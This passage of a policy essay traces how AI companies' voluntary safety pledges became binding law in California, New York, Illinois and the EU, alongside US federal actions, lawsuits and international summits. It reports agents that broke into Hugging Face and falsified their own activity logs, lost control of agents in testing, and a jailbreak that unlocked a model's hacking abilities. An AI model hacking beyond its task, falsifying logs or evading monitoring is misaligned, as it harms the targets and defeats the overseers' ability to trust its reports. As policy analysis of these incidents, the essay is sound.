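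Security for model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, which its own counts rule out.) Eleven companies scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. Strong security is expensive, and outsiders can't easily see whether a company has it. Part of the low score probably reflects secrecy rather than weak security, because companies have their own reasons to protect their most valuable property from theft. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could presumably have disclosed more.

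Cost doesn't explain every result. Helping citizens understand AI should be cheap for companies of this size, yet none earned the point for it. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws is also fairly cheap, but half of the companies scored zero on it. Marking AI-generated sound and images takes substantial engineering, yet the eight companies that made models to generate them averaged 84 percent. Six of those eight help to run the body that writes the main technical standard for marking, so they were promising to adopt a system they had helped design.

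A better explanation is that companies keep the promises that suit their business. They do less to keep promises that would make it easier for outsiders to find fault with them, even when those promises cost little. Responsible Care likewise seems to have done more to prevent accidents, which companies wanted to avoid anyway, than to cut routine emissions.

On this pattern, the accord's signatories will probably hire their auditors on time, because doing so costs little and may reassure customers and investors. Fixing what the auditors find could be much more expensive, especially if it delays a model. The hardest promise to keep is to stop developing a model that a company cannot make safe, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic gave that reason for withdrawing its own version of the promise, and the reason would be much weaker if a law required every developer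 to stop at the same point.

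## How pledges became law in three US states and the European Union

In 2023 a few AI companies voluntarily published safety frameworks, their policies for dealing with dangerous models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, and California has required the largest developers to do so since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their safety measures and follow their own policies, but none sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

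### One promise, from company policy to law

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft that December. Each company wrote its own rules and could change or drop them. In the Seoul pledge, companies that had no framework promised to publish one, though many of them missed the deadline.

California's legislature cited developers' existing practices to justify SB 53. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

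SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

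Under SB 53, the company still chooses what its framework contains. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise about training more capable models, as long as it published its reasons.

### The failure of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener had proposed a stricter law in 2024, SB 1047, which covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, keep the means to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had duties.

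OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical".

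California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The quotation comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which Wiener followed in his next bill, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to produce evidence, which legislators can use to write better laws later.

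The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor", and legislators weakened it further before it passed. They added an audit requirement in July 2025 but later removed it, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

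Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed federal or European rules instead. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

OpenAI has since become friendlier to such laws. It welcomed New York's law in December 2025. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the three states' rules into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). After its agents broke into Hugging Face that July, its leaders called for a stronger SB 53. The chemical industry similarly fought the 1986 law on reporting toxic releases, then praised the results nine years later. But a single national rule benefits a company that already has to satisfy three states,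 so OpenAI's current support doesn't show that it would have accepted these duties without the state laws.

Wiener thinks the veto was a mistake and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. The audit dates support this estimate, since SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and the first American law to require them, in Illinois, does so from 2028. Two members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

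### The terms of the three state laws

California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. All three states put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern "catastrophic" risks. California defines these as risks that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping control.

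| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
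| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished work on SB 53. That version was tougher than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version "closely tracks" California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York kept a shorter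 reporting deadline and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That power may matter more than the deadline, because officials could tighten the requirements without a new statute.

Illinois went further than either. Varona (2026) reports in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* that the state's House unanimously passed SB 315, which mandates audits. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own published standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with undemanding standards could therefore pass every year, a weakness that Responsible Care's outside audits also had.

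### Which promises became duties

The next table compares the companies' main pledges with the duties in these three laws and in the EU's AI Act.

| Promise or duty | Earlier voluntary pledge | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | All three states |
| Publish a report on each new model | White House, 2023 | All three states |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023 | EU; the states make companies describe their security and keep to it |
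| Mark AI-generated sound and images | White House, 2023 | EU |
| Report serious incidents to the government by a deadline | None | All three states and the EU |
| Protect employees who report dangers | None | California, Illinois and the EU |
| Hire an independent auditor | None before Illinois acted | Illinois |
| Hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Seoul, 2024 | None |
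| Reward outsiders who report flaws | White House, 2023 | None |
| Study AI's harm to society | White House, 2023 | None |

Legislators mostly codified promises that companies were already keeping, such as reporting what their models can do. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection go beyond the pledges because they give officials information that a company might prefer to withhold.

For audits, the law came before the pledge, reversing the usual order. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and in September six companies promised at the White House to hire outside auditors. Five months before that promise, no American law required an audit of any of them. The Illinois law apparently helped prompt the pledge, though the companies had other reasons to make it, including the summer's break-ins.

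None of the three states requires companies to keep the most demanding Seoul promise, which is to hold back a model they cannot make safe enough. An early version of the RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, but legislators removed it. CSIS illustrates this gap with Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. That was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but another company might have released the model. California enforces such a promise indirectly if a company includes it in its framework, but only until the company removes it.

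### The European route

The European Union started with binding duties and then let industry help work out the details. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Because these duties are broad, the EU had independent experts draft a code of practice with advice from about a thousand companies, scholars and campaigners. The experts published it in July 2025.

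Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. A signatory can cite the code as evidence that it complies, while a company that refuses has to show regulators in some other way that it meets the same duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

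The code's safety chapter resembles a more detailed version of the Seoul pledge. Signatories write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. No other rule in these regimes comes as close to the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky, though each company decides what risk is acceptable. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified experts. Signatories have between two and fifteen days to report an incident, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

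European rules cover more models and more risks than the American ones. Their strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates of three models above the Californian threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Those are probably undercounts, because leading companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use. The code also covers risks that the states omit, such as large-scale manipulation.

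The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

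In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. These rules were due that August and would now start in December 2027 or later. Companies also got a few extra months to begin marking the output of existing image and sound generators. The industry had asked for broader delays, but the dates did not change for the duties on frontier models, the part of the Act that most resembled the industry's own pledges.

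### The first year of SB 53

In February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

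Under SB 53, the dispute was about whether a company had broken the law, where in 2025 it would have been about the company's reputation. The answer depended on a sentence the company had written. In its reply, OpenAI accepted that it had a duty to follow its framework, but the reply also shows why companies now have a reason to write vaguely. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law only asks a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

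The incident-reporting duty had a worse start. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This definition was a closer fit because OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their activity logs.

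That definition excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so a regulator could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state could still have answered that the deception didn't raise the risk of catastrophe enough. The law was written partly for AI systems that escape control, but it did not lead to a report when some systems escaped.

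Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily find out, because incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that the government receive enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois could still learn from California's experience, since their laws have not yet taken effect.

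### How courts can turn a pledge into a duty

A pledge can acquire legal force without new legislation, for example through negligence law, which requires a company that fails to take reasonable care to compensate the people it harms. Courts deciding what was reasonable often look at what other companies do and at the defendant's own safety policies. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities because they pledged to, a developer that skips the tests will find it harder to defend itself, even if it never signed a pledge.

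Common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive proof. In a well-known 1932 American case, a court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. The judge thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. So a court could require more of AI companies than they have pledged. But a negligence claim requires that someone has already suffered harm, and a trial can take years.

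The other way is through laws against deceiving customers. A company that advertises a precaution it does not take may be liable even if nobody has been hurt. This gives detailed promises legal weight, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits that problem, because a large developer in California cannot avoid liability by publishing nothing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing these ideas in a lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Both laws are much older than SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control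 of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive.

He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading message, which could make the total for ChatGPT enormous. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $265,000 penalty.

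OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first argument is legally weak for the same reason the tugboat company lost. The second may matter more because it bears on whether a court order is still needed.

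Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective products and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. It mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went much further, asking the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without safeguards from a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

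If the judge granted the request, a Florida court would impose a stricter duty than any state legislature has. The request looks ambitious because it would restrict models that do not exist yet, while the harms in the complaint come from a product already on sale. The part about minors follows more directly from the evidence. Even if both states lose, other companies' lawyers will have read the complaints and may ask whether their own companies' public statements about safety are true.

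### Whether three states make a cascade

Three states passed these laws in a little over nine months. That is 6 percent of the fifty states, far below the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm needs to reach its tipping point. Similar bills were still before the legislatures of Michigan and Massachusetts when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026, and a bill in Utah had stalled earlier that year after the White House opposed it. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different kind of law, which sets up a system of independent organisations that verify AI safety.

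The laws quickly became alike, which is the strongest sign of a cascade. New York gave up its own definitions and penalties to match California's, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the "Sacramento Effect". CSIS thinks that other bills shifted towards SB 53 once it had passed in a form the industry could accept. Illinois then copied most of the model but added audits, so copying did not always make the rules weaker.

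Peer pressure is only one explanation for the laws' similarity. State legislators coordinated their bills, and the same few companies lobbied on all of them. The same experts were also involved in several jurisdictions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the European code and California's expert report. This looks more like norm emergence than a cascade, because the laws still depended on a small network of norm entrepreneurs.

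Political support also remains uneven. Democratic governors signed all three laws, but there are some signs of wider appeal, such as the unanimous vote in the Illinois House and the Republican sponsor of Michigan's bill, Sarah Lightner (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

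A few state laws may be enough to bind most large developers, however, because each applies to any large developer that does business in the state, and few could stay out of California. The landmine ban, by contrast, needed many members because each country that joined the treaty gave up only its own mines. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the three have in effect set a national standard, because developers will run the same models everywhere.

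California is therefore a critical state in nearly the model's original sense. Now that its law is in force, more states passing the same text would change little about how companies behave, although they would make the rules harder to repeal and let more attorneys general enforce them. But a single state that added a new duty, as Illinois did with audits, could change how the whole industry behaves.

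## What the US federal government has done instead of legislating

Congress could override all three state laws, or extend their duties to the whole country, with a single statute. By early December 2026 it had done neither. The federal government has instead relied on company pledges, such as the September accord, and on powers the president already has. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which is a stronger step than any of the state laws provides for. It did so through an unpublished letter and reversed the decision eighteen days later.

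### Executive orders and pre-emption

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct them to use powers that Congress has granted, but it cannot create new ones. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued one that used a 1950 law on defence production to make companies tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations (the threshold California later adopted) and share their safety test results. Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order because he thought it hindered innovation. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*), ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

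Republicans in Congress then tried pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision, and an attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot override a state law, so the team would have to persuade judges that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with an existing federal one.

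Supporters of the state laws have since been offered more in return for pre-emption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws but also given companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the government block unsafe models. The 2025 proposal would have overridden the state laws without replacing them. By the end of September, talks between the parties had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections. Pre-emption is therefore still only a proposal, and the three state laws stand.

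### The June order and the secret framework

Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but called it off, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations given early access.

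The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Lawyers writing for Just Security, an online law journal, thought the administration could not have gone further without a statute, and predicted that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. The NYU Stern centre noted that the order still created a government test for when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

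Officials finished the framework in early August and showed it only to the companies they had invited. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the government's review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model and log everyone who used it. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, although a developer cannot recall one after releasing it.

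Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to prevent hacking. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company said in a report carried by the Miami Herald. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the newest Mythos model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic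 could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis that draws on press reports, another American company had told officials that researchers could use one to reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases. The government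 did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. It is doubtful that either applied. Someone abroad who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and the Commerce Department had told companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The military intelligence regulation also applies only to particular countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

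The department's best reply may be that a foreign company could acquire some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which involves asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of ordinary software does not count as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

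An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. The withdrawal restored customers' access, but it may also mean that no court ever decides whether the order was lawful. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

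### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

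In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice but not in law. He had explained his reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government force a rival's product off the market.

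Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but some opponents of regulation agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as involuntary licensing that was merely called voluntary. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

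The case for calling the framework licensing rests mainly on two releases in one month, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. A better test would be a company refusing a government request and releasing its model anyway. Until that happens, it is hard to know whether the framework is voluntary in practice.

### Why executive pressure is not binding law

If the letter to Anthropic was lawful, it created a legal duty, because exporting something without a required licence is an offence. But it was an order to one company under existing law, not a rule for the industry. The request to OpenAI created no legal duty. The table compares the two federal measures with California's statute.

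| | California's SB 53 | Federal framework | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Every large developer | Nobody; developers choose to take part | Anthropic |
| Can the public read it? | Yes | No | Yes, but only because Bloomberg published it |
| How a company can contest it | Defend itself in court | No right to sue under the order | Apply for a licence or sue |
| How it can end | Repeal, a court ruling or federal pre-emption | The president withdraws it | The Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days |

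Export controls are hard to challenge in court. The 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from the statute normally used to sue federal agencies, so challengers mostly have to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. A company that gives in to a government request has no formal decision to challenge.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a norm to develop. Anthropic was penalized more severely than any company had been for breaking a safety pledge, even though it had broken no published rule and the government had reportedly approved the release. Other developers could learn from this to consult officials before a launch, but not how strong their safeguards need to be. In Jurkovich's terms, there is a penalty and a particular actor, but no particular action that the actor ought to have performed.

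Unpublished rules also leave room for favouritism. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model is allowed to say. Conner worries that officials could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Neither describes an actual case. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models when it received the letter, and some observers suspected the government of singling it out, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government could have answered that suspicion by publishing its reasons.

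### The bills in Congress

Two senators tried to pass AI bills in September by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. The first was John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who on 16 September brought up the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies to build an emergency shut-off for superintelligent models. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul said Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*).

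Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September, the day executives signed the accord at the White House. The bill would reportedly have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

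Unanimous consent works like the consensus rule that held up talks on landmines and autonomous weapons, but Senate leaders can also schedule a vote on a bill, and sixty of the hundred senators can end debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any AI bill, although Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill. The two objections show that each bill had at least one opponent, but not how the rest of the Senate would have voted.

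Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a much stricter law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

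None of the three bills had become law by early December, a month after the elections. Warner had promised to keep pushing his. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a ban, according to Newsweek. Casar has turned to the next Congress, where he wants to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

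### The arguments over a federal statute

Opponents of a federal law worry about losing to China. RANE warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing products abroad. Opponents also want developers to be free to experiment without licences or what *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls "thickets of technical standards". Finally, they object that a statute would age quickly. If Congress defined dangerous models by computing power, the definition might soon cover ordinary models and miss smaller dangerous ones.

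The objections to strict licensing based on China and innovation are reasonable, but they apply just as much to what the government already does. RANE was criticising the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, not a bill. Blocking a statute does not protect companies from federal control, and unpublished rules may be harder to plan around than published ones.

Supporters of a statute mostly accept that the government will sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic protested against the June letter but still said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule him. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants to require companies to report serious incidents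 and give the government the power to investigate them, because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

The objection that a law would go out of date is harder to answer, because officials can change an unpublished framework in a day, while Congress may take years to amend a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest writing rules for large AI developers instead of particular models, so that the law would not need a new definition for each generation of technology. The three states' laws already do this in part through their revenue threshold. Congress could also let an agency update the details, as New York has done, though the agency would need experts who understand the models.

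## Agreements between governments on AI

Governments have issued non-binding declarations on AI at four international summits since 2023, and the number of countries endorsing them has grown from 28 to 89. The Council of Europe's treaty is the only one meant to bind states on AI in general, and by late October 2026 it had one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

### Four summits

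Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but promised only to cooperate, study the risks and "as appropriate act", a commitment so loose that attending meetings could satisfy it.

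The summit led several countries to set up safety institutes to test models, and an international group of scientists began publishing reports on AI risks. But the political mood soon changed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that within two years the British and American institutes had been given new names, neither of which contains the word "safety".

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closest to a checkable promise in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to work out thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that the risks also included models evading human oversight, and that China attended but did not join the agreement.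 Governments were to develop proposals over the following months, but the statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contains no thresholds. By then, some companies that had made their own pledge at Seoul had published limits for their models.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and poorer countries' access to AI. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against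 excessive regulation.

Both countries endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026. In the text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments "take note of" or "recognize" platforms and guides on subjects such as job skills and energy efficiency. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk".

| Summit | Countries | Share of UN members | United States | China | Closest thing to a checkable promise |
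|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 15% | Joined | Joined | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 | 14% | Joined | Did not join | Develop thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 30% | Did not join | Joined | Start a UN panel and dialogue on AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | 46% | Joined | Joined | None |

The Paris percentage excludes the Vatican, which signed but is not a UN member. Counting New Zealand, which joined a year late, would bring the Bletchley declaration's total to 29.

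### The one-third test

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of states have adopted it, which is about 64 of the United Nations' 193 members. Well over that number of states have backed the New Delhi declaration.

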